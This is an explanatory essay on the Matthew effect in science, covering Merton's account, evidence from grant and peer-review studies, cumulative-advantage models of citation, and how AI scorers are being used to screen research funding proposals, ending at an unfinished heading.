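# The Matthew effect in science and in AI scoring of research for funding

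## What is the Matthew effect, and what would it mean for a machine to have it?

The Matthew effect in science is the tendency of recognised scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for work of equal quality. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given". It can lead to a related effect, cumulative advantage, in which success raises the chance of later success, so small early gaps grow over a career.

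Sociologists developed both ideas to describe human readers, referees and prize committees. Research funders and publishers have since begun to let AI models score proposals and papers. Some of these models learn from past citations or funding decisions, which Merton thought were skewed. Whether a model repeats the skew depends on what the skew is, and Merton used one name for several different things in his paper.

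### Credit for the same work

Most of Merton's evidence came from long interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with American Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little. One physicist among them said the world "tends to give the credit to [already] famous people".

Merton concentrated on cases where scientists contribute about equally and differ only in fame, such as joint papers, because famous scientists might otherwise get more credit for doing better work. A laureate in medicine admitted that when he reads a list of authors, he remembers the name he already knows, even if it comes last. Another often left his own name off joint work because readers would otherwise credit him with the idea. Zuckerman found that laureates tend to list a collaborator first, and do so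 much more often after winning the prize. This may not help much. One laureate told her that if his name came first, everyone took the others for technicians, and if it came last, he got the credit anyway.

The other situation is simultaneous discovery, in which two people reach the same result independently and the better-known one usually gets the recognition. When one physicist was unknown, he watched famous colleagues receive praise for things he had also worked out. Once he was famous, he suspected that he was receiving praise for other people's ideas. Merton saw a rough justice in this, since the two injustices cancel out, but he conceded in a note that they do so only for those who eventually become famous.

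Merton argued that the laureates' accounts could be trusted because they were describing an unfairness that benefited them, so they had no grievance to air. That makes them credible witnesses that the effect happens, but their accounts don't show how often it happens or how large it is.

Twenty years later, Merton added a case with citation counts in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988). The geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby had published two papers back to back in the same journal issue. They regarded the collaboration as fully equal and alternated the order of their names. Hubby came first on the paper that described the method, which received about 310 citations, and Lewontin came first on the paper that applied it, which received about 525. Lewontin was far better known to the population geneticists who formed the audience, and both men attributed the difference to the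 Matthew effect. The difference is suggestive, though a result may also attract more citations than a method for reasons unrelated to names.

In the clearest example from Merton's 1968 paper, Lord Rayleigh's name was accidentally left off a manuscript that went to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Rayleigh was already an eminent physicist, but the committee rejected the manuscript as the work of a crank. When the members learned who had written it, they found merit in the same text. Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behave this way. Experiments on human reviewers came later.

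Merton also described a gap in recognition that can arise without bias. The French Academy has only forty seats, so some people who deserve one are left out. Merton said they occupy the "forty-first chair", and they include Descartes, Molière, Rousseau and Proust. Mendeleev, Willard Gibbs and Oswald Avery likewise never won a Nobel Prize. Some of these omissions reflect bad judgement, but Merton attributed most of them to the fixed number of places. When places are limited, as they are under a funding budget, people of equal merit end up on different sides of a line, and everyone afterwards treats the line as if it marked a difference in merit.

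### What other scientists read

Merton's second claim is that a finding gets more attention when a high-ranking scientist announces it. Researchers cannot read everything. One survey he cites found that individual chemists read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. They therefore look for cues about what deserves their time, and the author's name is an easy one to use. In a study by the American Psychological Association, the authors' identity accounted for 15 to 23 per cent of psychologists' choices of what to read.

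The cue is then partly self-fulfilling. When readers see a new paper by Enrico Fermi, they expect that it probably matters because his earlier papers did. They therefore read it with special care and get more out of it than they would from the same text by a stranger. Merton thought this was partly useful because it spreads important work quickly, which bears on whether funders should concentrate their money. But he also saw a drawback. Mendel's papers on heredity got so little response that he declined to publish his further results.

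The supporting data are weaker than the argument. The sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole asked more than 1,300 American physicists whether they knew the work of 120 colleagues. On average, 85 per cent knew the work of a Nobel laureate, 72 per cent that of another member of the National Academy of Sciences, and 17 per cent that of a physicist without awards. But the ranking would be the same if physicists were known only for the quality of their work, and Merton called the evidence tangential because it covers whole careers rather than single papers. A later study by Stephen Cole compared physics papers of roughly equal quality and found that those by better-known authors were cited sooner. But Cole measured quality by later citations, and fame may have raised those too.

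This half of the theory matters for machines because a model that filters papers or proposals directs busy people's attention, as famous names used to.

### How advantage piles up

The 1968 paper discusses cumulative advantage only in a short section at the end, on universities. Six of them had trained 22 per cent of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, and 69 per cent of those who went on to win a Nobel Prize. The sequel describes cumulative advantage as a process. People start with small differences in training, workplace and equipment. Those who do well early, through ability or luck, get better posts, which bring money, assistants, strong colleagues and early news of what others are finding. These make it easier to produce good work, which earns recognition and leads to the next post. For people whose start looks ordinary, disadvantages accumulate in the same way.

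Merton emphasized what he called a bias for precocity. Schools and universities reward those who are good for their age, so late developers drop out before anyone learns what they could have done, and the poorer ones drop out first because their families cannot support them. This loss is inherently hard to count. In one sample of 120 university physicists, five of the thirty who started slowly became highly productive, which Merton noted could be described as "only" five or "as many as" 17 per cent, depending on taste.

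The evidence is mixed on whether inequality among scientists grows over their careers. Paul Allison and John Stewart compared about two thousand American scientists of different career ages at a single point in time and found that publications and citations were more unequal among the older ones. When Allison and other colleagues followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time, inequality in publications grew with age, but inequality in citation rates did not. Merton reported this discrepancy as unexplained.

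The process does not continue indefinitely. Merton pointed out that if it did, Harvard, Columbia and the Rockefeller would have taken nearly all the American laureates, instead of about a third. He speculated that several things might limit it: talented people leave to get out of their teachers' shadow, smaller universities put all their money into one or two departments, and elected governments deliberately spread funds around. The figures in his two papers are consistent with the last of these. Ten institutions received 38 per cent of federal support in 1962, and ten universities received 28 per cent of federal money for academic research in 1981, although the two counts may not cover quite the same spending.

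The 1968 paper named only Merton as its author, but Zuckerman contributed more than that suggests. She supplied the interviews and many of the figures on where laureates trained and worked, and she was one of the four people at Columbia who turned cumulative advantage into a research programme in the late 1960s. The byline was itself an example of the effect the paper described, in which credit for shared work tends to go to the better-known partner. When Merton reprinted the paper in 1973, he added a note saying that it should have appeared under both their names.

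### Two equal papers

Merton's scientists may differ in ability, so the Matthew effect may not be the only reason some get more recognition than others. Pólya's urn, a model from the 1920s, removes this doubt by starting with no differences. The original model uses coloured balls, but it works equally well with citations. Suppose papers A and B are equally good and start with one citation each. Each new citation goes to A or B, with a probability proportional to the number of citations that paper already has.

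The first new citation is equally likely to go to A or B. If A gets it, the count is two to one, so A gets the next with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both of the first two is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, B also gets both with probability 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one each. Every split is equally likely for any number of new citations. Each order in which A gets *k* of *n* new citations has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. The product is 1/(*n* + 1) whatever *k* is, so after a hundred new citations, a split of 100 to 0 is as likely as 50 to 50.

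In the long run, A's share of the citations settles at a fixed value. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the theorem that, from this start, the final share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It is above three quarters in a quarter of histories and below one quarter in another quarter, so in half of all histories one of two identical papers ends with at least three quarters of the citations. If each new citation were instead an independent coin toss, the chance of either paper getting 75 or more of the first hundred would be less than one in a million.

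The early draws decided which paper came out ahead, but anyone who saw only the final counts would conclude that it was much better. Later draws from the plain urn mostly preserve this early luck rather than magnify it. At 75 to 25, the leader can expect three quarters of the citations that follow, so the gap in citations keeps widening while the *proportion* stays, on average, the same.

Small changes to the rule can completely change the outcome. If the pull of past citations rises more slowly than their number (as the square root, for instance), the two papers drift back to equal shares. If it rises faster, say as the square, one paper eventually takes every new citation, a result that *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) sets out in general form. Even a very weak levelling force can equalise the shares. Pemantle describes a variant in which each draw adds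 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, and the shares still go to one half, but extremely slowly. For an average lead to halve, the number of draws must be multiplied by a figure about 150 digits long. How strongly a scoring system responds to past success therefore matters a good deal, as does how soon any correction takes hold.

### Price's model of citation

Derek de Solla Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) adapted Pólya's urn to a real literature, which has millions of papers and keeps growing. Price pointed out that Pólya's version is two-sided, since a citation for paper B makes paper A's next citation less likely. This matches the whole of Matthew's verse, in which the poor also lose what they have. Price made his version one-sided, so that success raises the chance of more success but the absence of a citation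 doesn't count as an event.

*The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008) gives the modern statement of the model, in which papers arrive one at a time and each cites *m* earlier papers on average. The chance that an existing paper receives a given citation is proportional to *k* + 1, where *k* is the number of citations it already has. The 1 stands for publication itself, and without it no paper could get its first citation. For large *k*, the fraction of papers with *k* citations falls off as *k* to the power −(2 + 1/*m*). This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large counts are rare but far more common than they would be if every paper were equally likely to be cited.

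The simplest case, in which each new paper cites one earlier paper, can be worked out by hand. The fraction of papers with *k* citations is 4/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)(*k* + 3)). The table compares these fractions with those for a literature in which every earlier paper is equally likely to be cited.

| | Every paper equally likely | Chance proportional to citations plus one |
|---|---|---|
| Papers never cited | 50% | 67% |
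| Papers with ten or more citations | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Share of all citations those papers hold | 1% | 32% |

No paper in either column is better than any other.

The model fits real citation counts surprisingly well for such a simple one. Price expected an exponent near 3 for citations gathered over a single year and measured 3.2. The model also implies that the earliest papers in a field should stay ahead indefinitely, which Newman tested on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks. The earliest tenth averaged 101 citations each, the next tenth 26, and the most recent tenth 0.08. The model had predicted a lead of about that size and duration.

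But the same data contain late papers with far more citations than the model allows, which Newman took as a hopeful sign that scientists respond to content. He also found no first-mover effect in another field, adult neural stem cells. Price too had left room for judgement. He calculated that citations compound slowly at first, so that a paper needs about 14 successes before it gains one new citation a year. The early citations must therefore have another source. He supposed that peers judge a new paper soon after it appears and give it a "first pulse" of citations, which usually determines its future. An AI scorer that ranks new papers, or proposals for unwritten papers, acts at this same early stage.

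A good fit to the citation data also doesn't prove that citations compound. *Science of science* (2022) points out in its review of citation models that citations might be skewed simply because some papers attract them at a higher underlying rate. A few excellent papers and many dull ones would produce a long tail even without compounding.

### How an AI scorer is made

An AI scorer is any model that grades, ranks or filters papers, proposals or research ideas. Most recent ones start from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns to read and write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. If the training text includes scientific papers, reference lists and news of prizes, the model can learn who is famous even if nobody meant to teach it. A funder or publisher can then give the model a proposal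 and a list of criteria and ask for a score. Alternatively, developers can train it further on labelled examples, where the label may be a citation count or a past decision to fund or reject. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer of this second kind, trained on 720,341 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, and the one with more citations was labelled as better. The model reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks one, and training rewards it when its pick matches the label. Pairing the papers this way removes differences of field and age, but not any effect the authors' reputations had on the citation counts.

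### Three tests

For a machine to have the Matthew effect can only mean that a certain pattern appears in its scores or in their consequences, since a model has no career to protect and no eminent colleagues to please. The pattern needs to be specified because even sociologists use the vocabulary loosely. DiPrete and Eirich reviewed sociological work on cumulative advantage and found that the term had taken on several distinct meanings. Three questions need separate answers.

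A test for **status bias** checks whether the score changes when only the author's name, institution or record changes. It deliberately repeats what happened to Rayleigh's manuscript by accident. This is the easiest of the tests to run because the text stays the same, so nobody has to agree on how good it is. The result can be harder to interpret. A bonus for a famous name is difficult to defend when scoring a finished paper, but an applicant's record may help predict whether the work in a proposal will get done.

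**Concentration** concerns how much of the citations or money goes to a small fraction of papers or people, and whether that share is larger than quality explains. Citations cannot be the measure of quality because they may themselves reflect the Matthew effect, so researchers have to compare a model's choices with something else, such as random choices or those of experts. Credit can also become concentrated when names are hidden. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, ask whether this still happens when a model has no information about who is already famous.

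An AI scorer creates a **feedback loop** if today's scores shape tomorrow's data in a way that makes the gap between candidates grow. Scores influence who gets funded, funding produces papers and citations, and these become the data for the next round of scoring. Studying a single round cannot reveal this. A test has to follow candidates that start out equal over time, and it has to distinguish a gap that persists, as in Pólya's urn, from one that widens as a proportion. Hiding authors' names would not be enough to rule out a loop, since a gap formed between the two papers in the urn example even though they had no names attached.

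## How strong is the effect when humans judge?

A few scientists hold a large share of the citations and grant money, but this doesn't prove a Matthew effect, just as skewed citation counts don't prove one for papers. Those scientists may have been better all along. Following careers over time doesn't settle the question either, because a scientist who pulls further ahead each year may be benefiting from her reputation, or her colleagues may only gradually be learning how good she is. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) adds that reputation may not rise in proportion to ability, if the very best receive most of the recognition.

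Pólya's urn shows how hard it can be to tell the Matthew effect from differences in quality. In the urn model, two equal papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have. In a second model, past citations have no influence and the papers differ in quality. Paper A gets each new citation with a fixed probability *p*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of any particular order in which A gets *k* of *n* citations is then the average of *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all values of *p*. This equals *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, which is also the probability in the urn model. Any given citation history is therefore as likely under one model as under the other, so nobody could tell them apart from citations alone, even with a complete record of the order in which the citations arrived.

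Researchers therefore look for events that change a scientist's success or visible status without changing her ability or the text under review.

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Bol and colleagues studied the Dutch research council's Veni grant, which gives €250,000 to scientists who have recently finished a doctorate. Committees score the applicants, and everyone above a fixed line gets the money. Close to the line the order is nearly random, so applicants just above and just below it should be about equally able. Comparing these two groups (a near-miss comparison) isolates the effect of the grant itself.

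Four years later, the narrow winners had received on average €40,000 more than the narrow losers from the main Dutch and European grant schemes, not counting the Veni itself. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners had received more than twice as much as the losers. The winners' later grants were no bigger than the losers', but they won them more often. Winning also raised the chance of being a full professor 10 to 16 years later, from 19 per cent to 28 per cent.

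Differences in ability don't seem to explain this. If they did, later success should also differ between other neighbouring ranks, such as the lowest-ranked winners and those just above them, and it did not. Winning the grant led to more grants later, but papers, citations and the h-index (a measure that combines the two) showed no jump at the funding cutoff, either before or after the award.

Part of the gap opened because losers stopped applying. Among the narrow winners, 59 per cent later applied for the next grant in the series, the mid-career Vidi, and 26 per cent of all narrow winners won one. Among the narrow losers, 40 per cent applied and 10 per cent of all narrow losers won. So about 44 per cent of the winners who applied succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of the losers who applied. At the losers' success rate, 15 per cent of the winners would have won a Vidi, so their extra applications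 explain 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. At the winners' success rate, the extra applications explain about 8. The rest could come from reviewers who were impressed by the earlier award, which is closest to what Merton had in mind. But the winners may also have had more time and money to write a good proposal, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

The Dutch effect is large compared with the effect at other funders. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) ran similar comparisons on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. Of the applicants who had won an early-career grant, 26 per cent won a later grant, compared with 15 per cent of those who had not. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, and there was roughly a 9 per cent chance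 that winning gave no advantage. Most of the raw gap therefore came from differences between the applicants.

Traag and colleagues also modelled the whole pool of applicants, inferring each person's quality from citations and review scores. An average applicant had a 36 per cent chance of applying again within five years after a win, compared with 29 per cent after a loss. An earlier grant did not raise later review scores, although this result varied with the funder and the assumptions. If this is right, much of the cumulative advantage in funding can arise without biased judges. One weakness is that most of these funders have no sharp cut-off, so the researchers had to estimate where the line lay. Another is that they could not follow rejected applicants who next applied to a different funder.

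British data show the same split between money and output. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 people who reached the final stage of early-career competitions at the Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. The winners later raised more research income, but overall they published no more than the losers and gained no more citations. Among women, however, winners did gain more citations than losers. This is weaker evidence than a near-miss comparison because it adjusts only for recorded characteristics, such as age, earlier funding and publications.

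### Do narrow losers do better work?

A study of American biomedical scientists seems to point the other way. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won an R01 grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with those who narrowly missed one. An R01 averages $1.3 million over five years. The scientists applied between 1990 and 2005, and the two groups looked alike beforehand.

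Over the next ten years, the losers who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the winners, and their papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of the losers' papers were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners'. The losers' papers also drew 18.8 per cent more citations on average in those years, and 11 per cent more in the following five.

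But many losers left the NIH system. Wang and colleagues estimated that a narrow loss raised the chance of disappearing from it for at least the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker losers were the ones who left, those remaining would look better as a group without having improved. To test this, the researchers removed winners from the data until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. They removed winners with many papers but few highly cited ones, which made the remaining winners look better. The losers still did better than the winners, so the researchers concluded that dropout was only part of the explanation and that failure may have taught people something or made them try harder.

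Traag and colleagues point out that the test is less strict than it looks. Suppose that each group starts with 100 equally able people. A random 50 of the winners continue, but only the 40 most cited losers do. Removing the ten least cited winners leaves 40 people in each group. But the remaining winners are the top 40 of a random 50, while the remaining losers are the top 40 of all 100, so the losers still look better even though losing did not improve their work.

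The records of the six funders fit this explanation fairly well. Near the funding line, rejected applicants who reapplied had higher citation rates between their two applications, as Wang and colleagues had found. When Traag and colleagues included those who never reapplied, the difference disappeared. One referee of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* noted that the setback effect seemed to come from just one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

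The Dutch and American studies also seem to disagree about money. In the first five years, the unsuccessful American applicants received $0.27 million less from the NIH than the successful ones, but the gap then closed, whereas the Dutch gap kept growing. This may be because the studies counted different people. Bol and colleagues averaged over everyone, including people who never applied again, while the American figures cover only scientists who stayed in the system and so leave out the people whose careers the rejection damaged most.

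### A prize for papers already written

A grant changes both what a scientist can do and how others see her. Researchers can isolate the effect of her reputation by looking at papers she finished before the grant, which the money cannot improve. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang did this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2012) for scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research foundation. Investigators keep their university jobs, receive large research budgets and add the institute's name to their affiliation.

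The researchers paired papers that appointees had published before their appointment with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields but had not been appointed. The two papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors and had gathered citations at nearly the same pace until the appointment. This strict matching left 3,636 pairs, covering about half of the appointees' earlier papers. Any gap in citations that opened after the appointment should reflect a change in how readers saw the author.

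Most papers gained hardly any extra citations from the appointment. Those published two years before it showed no gain, and neither did older papers as a group. Papers published the year before it received about three extra citations in the following year and 24 over ten years. The matched papers collected 68 in total, so the gain was about a third, though it would move a typical paper only from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. Azoulay and colleagues called the shift relatively small but still meaningful.

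Among these recent papers, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer topics and for appointees who were less eminent to begin with. Readers seem to rely more on the author's name when they have little other evidence of quality. Names may therefore matter more for grant proposals, which describe work that nobody has done yet. Bol and colleagues also expected this, because panels often have explicit instructions to assess the applicant's promise.

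The study also shows that a looser method can easily exaggerate the effect. When Azoulay and colleagues matched scientists on their records and looked at papers written *after* the appointment, the appointees' papers had ten more citations each, or 12 per cent more. Comparing only papers from the same journal removed more than a third of that advantage. Even then, the appointees' larger research budgets may have made their later papers better.

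The comparison is limited because everyone in it had already won something. The results show what happens when a successful scientist becomes more successful, but provide little evidence about the difference between a well-known author and an unknown one.

### The same manuscript under different names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested for status bias using a finance paper by two members of the research team: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, and the paper was not yet online. The editor of a real journal sent it out for review with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither.

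| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

These figures come from 313 reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before seeing any author's name. Reviewers who saw Smith's name not only gave a better overall verdict but were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions.

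At many journals the invitation already shows the author's name, which affects who agrees to review. Of the people who replied, 38.5 per cent accepted when the invitation named Smith and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Those who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's judged it less harshly than the reviewers in the table did. This reduced his disadvantage relative to anonymous review enough that it was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage persisted.

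The experiment is unusually well controlled, but it used only one paper and one pair of names, one very famous and the other little known. *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous* reports that the team could not rule out that some reviewers reacted to perceived race or origin, since Smith is a white American and Inoua is a dark-skinned citizen of Niger.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested a more ordinary range of authors than laureates and novices, using all the submissions to a computer science conference. Four people reviewed each paper. Two could see the authors' names and institutions (single-blind review) and two could not (double-blind review). Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, seeing a top university by 1.58, and seeing a top company by 2.10. These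 effects would raise a 50 per cent chance of a positive recommendation to 62, 61 and 68 per cent, respectively.

The reviewers had some say in which papers they got, which complicates the comparison. Those who could see the authors' names asked for 22 per cent fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions, so the two groups may not have been equally suited to the papers they reviewed. The experiment also ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how many final decisions the names would have changed.

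Tomkins and colleagues describe several earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. The invented names and institutions may not explain the rejections, because nobody resubmitted papers under their original names for comparison, and reviewers often disagree anyway. When a large machine learning conference sent some submissions to two separate panels, the results implied that a second selection would have accepted only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers chosen the first time. Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. She found no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions,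 but those at institutions in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were.

Disagreement among reviewers makes status bias hard to see in any individual decision. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a field experiment in which 530 conference submissions went through both single-blind and double-blind review. Single-blind reviewers, who could see authors' names, favoured papers with more senior coauthors. Only 40 per cent of the top-rated papers were the same under both systems, but part of that difference was noise rather than a response to names.

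It is less clear that hiding names helps unknown authors. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that research groups in the top third by citations got lower ratings under double-blind review, but those in the bottom third didn't get higher ones. Acceptances hardly changed, because many of the prestigious groups' papers would have been accepted either way. Perhaps reviewers give famous authors a bonus and treat everyone else as more or less anonymous. The penalty for Inoua's name doesn't fit this explanation. Neither does a study by Smirnova and colleagues, in which acceptances of low-prestige authors rose by 5.6 per cent when journals encouraged authors to remove their names (summarised in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Causal inference with textual data*, 2024).

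Chen and colleagues themselves found a slight bias in the opposite direction. They studied 5,313 borderline papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations, where an area chair makes the final decision after anonymous review. Among papers with similar ratings and content, those from high-ranking institutions had 0.82 times the odds of acceptance. The evidence is weak, since the 95 per cent confidence interval reached 1.00. Reviewers may have recognised some of the prestigious groups and rated them generously, and the chairs may have been correcting for it.

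### Who holds the citations

Citations became more concentrated, at least until 2015. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), by Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen, analysed about 26 million papers in the natural, health and agricultural sciences. It found that the share of citations held by the most-cited 1 per cent of authors rose from 14 per cent in 2000 to 21 per cent in 2015, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021).

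A growing Matthew effect could explain this rise, but so could changes in how scientists work. Teams grew over the same period, and the most-cited authors published more. If every author gets full credit for a joint paper, a laboratory head who puts her name on more papers gains a larger share of citations even if no paper is cited more often. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the researchers suggested that larger teams, big data and better measurement techniques could all have contributed, but said that establishing the link would take more research.

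Comparing papers with similar content gives slightly better evidence. In *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022) used the abstracts of nearly 20 million papers to identify countries doing similar research. Over nearly 35 years, the leading countries increasingly received more citations than others whose abstracts resembled theirs. This is a Matthew effect among countries if similar abstracts mean equally good work, which they may not.

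More recent figures show how unequally citations are distributed, but not whether the inequality is still growing. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that about 65 per cent of the citations of a leading university, such as Princeton or Cambridge, come from 10 per cent of its scientists, while the less productive half accounts for 3 per cent. Among the papers of an individual world-leading scientist, the top 10 per cent had on average 71 per cent of the citations, and the bottom half had 2.7 per cent. Each scientist's papers carry the same famous name, so differences in fame between authors cannot explain the gap between those papers. The papers may differ in quality, or early citations may have attracted later ones.

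### How large is the effect?

The size of status bias depends heavily on how famous the name is. On the scale Tomkins and colleagues used, compared with no name, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a recommendation to reject by about 3.2, and Inoua's name roughly halved them. Those are extreme cases, and a factor of 1.6 to 2 is a better guide for more typical famous authors and institutions. For published papers that readers have had a couple of years to judge, a new honour has close to no effect.

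The share of citations going to the top 1 per cent of scientists rose by half in fifteen years, to 21 per cent. None of these studies can show how much of that share is more than the scientists' work deserved.

Grant funding has a feedback loop. A narrow early win raised the chance of a later grant by 16 percentage points in the Netherlands, but by only about 2 at the six other funders. A good part of the effect comes from applicants who stop applying after a loss, which would happen no matter how fair the next panel was.

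## Where do AI models already score research for funding, and how accurate are they?

Most research funders that use AI do not let it judge proposals. Public funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway use it to find suitable reviewers (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, 2024). Only one of the five case studies in *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for funders (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), is about scoring proposals before review. It concerns the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona.

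Funders are under pressure to go further because they receive so many applications. Twelve funders around the world received on average 57 per cent more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, have risen by more than 80 per cent in seven years while the number of grants has halved. Part of the growth comes from applicants writing with LLMs, but Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter finances, which make each grant matter more to researchers and universities. Reviewers are also scarce, and about nine in ten of those UKRI asks say no.

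### Screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The foundation's main biomedical programme funds three-year projects in Spain and Portugal with up to €1 million each. Around 200 outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 applicants go on to interviews. Roughly one in twenty of all applicants wins a grant. Since 2023, AI has screened the proposals before the experts review them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who describe how the screening works, are employed by the foundation and its suppliers.

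The screen uses three language models that specialise in biomedical text. Their developers trained them on the full texts of proposals from earlier calls and peer reviewers' scores, but left out personal and organisational information about the applicants. They divided the old proposals into three classes by score. For the 2023 call, the bottom class held proposals scoring below 5.54 and the top class those above 6.19.

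Each of the three models assigns a new proposal to a class, and the system flags the proposal only if all three place it in the bottom class. This rule reduces wrongful flags, but by less than three independent assessments would, because the models all learned from the same scores and two of them are versions of the same base model.

Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes to full review.

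| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by the human checkers | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (on paper only) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in the 2025 round, 638 proposals went on to expert review and 34 won funding.

The 2022 trial is the most informative round because every proposal went through normal review while the screen ran in the background. The screen would have removed 86 proposals, one of which won a grant. A random selection of 86 would have included about four winners, so the screen did better than chance. But a representative of the foundation exaggerated in telling Nature that the screen takes out proposals with "no chance of being finally selected".

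The human check seems to be a weak safeguard. Both checkers had agreed to remove the proposal that won. The foundation had also given them 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and they rejected one that later won a grant. None of the 30 proposals they rescued in this round reached the interviews. One rescued in 2023 did, but it was not funded, so no rescued proposal won a grant in the two rounds for which the foundation has published outcomes. The checkers read the proposals only superficially, and some told the foundation that knowing the algorithm had already discarded a proposal might sway their judgment.

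The two winning projects that the checkers rejected were described very differently from projects that usually succeed in the programme. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the models may flag a good proposal because it is unusually innovative, since the models rely only on statistical similarity to past proposals. The researchers expect the checkers to catch such cases.

Before the trial, the foundation analysed the past reviews used to train the models for biases, such as by gender and geography, and found no evidence of systematic ones. This is reassuring about the training data, but a model can still put one group at a disadvantage, for instance by marking down the phrasing of people who are not writing in their first language. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which compares the share of women among the flagged proposals with their share among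 all applicants, but they give no results from it.

As of 2024, applicants could not appeal against removal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues considered the lack of an appeal the main problem with the system. The "la Caixa" Foundation does not screen all its programmes this way. The 2026 guide to its separate HealthCare Research call describes only a check of format and eligibility before experts read the proposals. The foundation forbids those experts to write their comments with AI, except for translation and grammar, but an AI tool checks their finished reports for errors and inconsistencies.

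### AI triage in Britain

CRANE, a British network of academics supported by UKRI, used AI to reject half of the proposals in a 2026 call for cybersecurity research before any person had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed in September. After a backlash, CRANE promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). By comparison, the la Caixa screen removed 11 per cent of proposals in 2025, and only after two people had looked at them.

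UKRI's own plans are more cautious. It wants to cut grant processing time by at least half by 2031, and in September 2026 it announced eight measures to help. Most of them, such as limiting the number of applications or having applicants review one another's proposals, don't involve AI scores. The AI measure starts with a retrospective trial, in which UKRI and the government's Metascience Unit will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

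UKRI had already funded similar research. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a 12-month project with the universities of Sheffield and Salford to test LLMs in four roles: weeding out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising human reviewers' opinions, and scoring single criteria such as originality.

### Rules for reviewers

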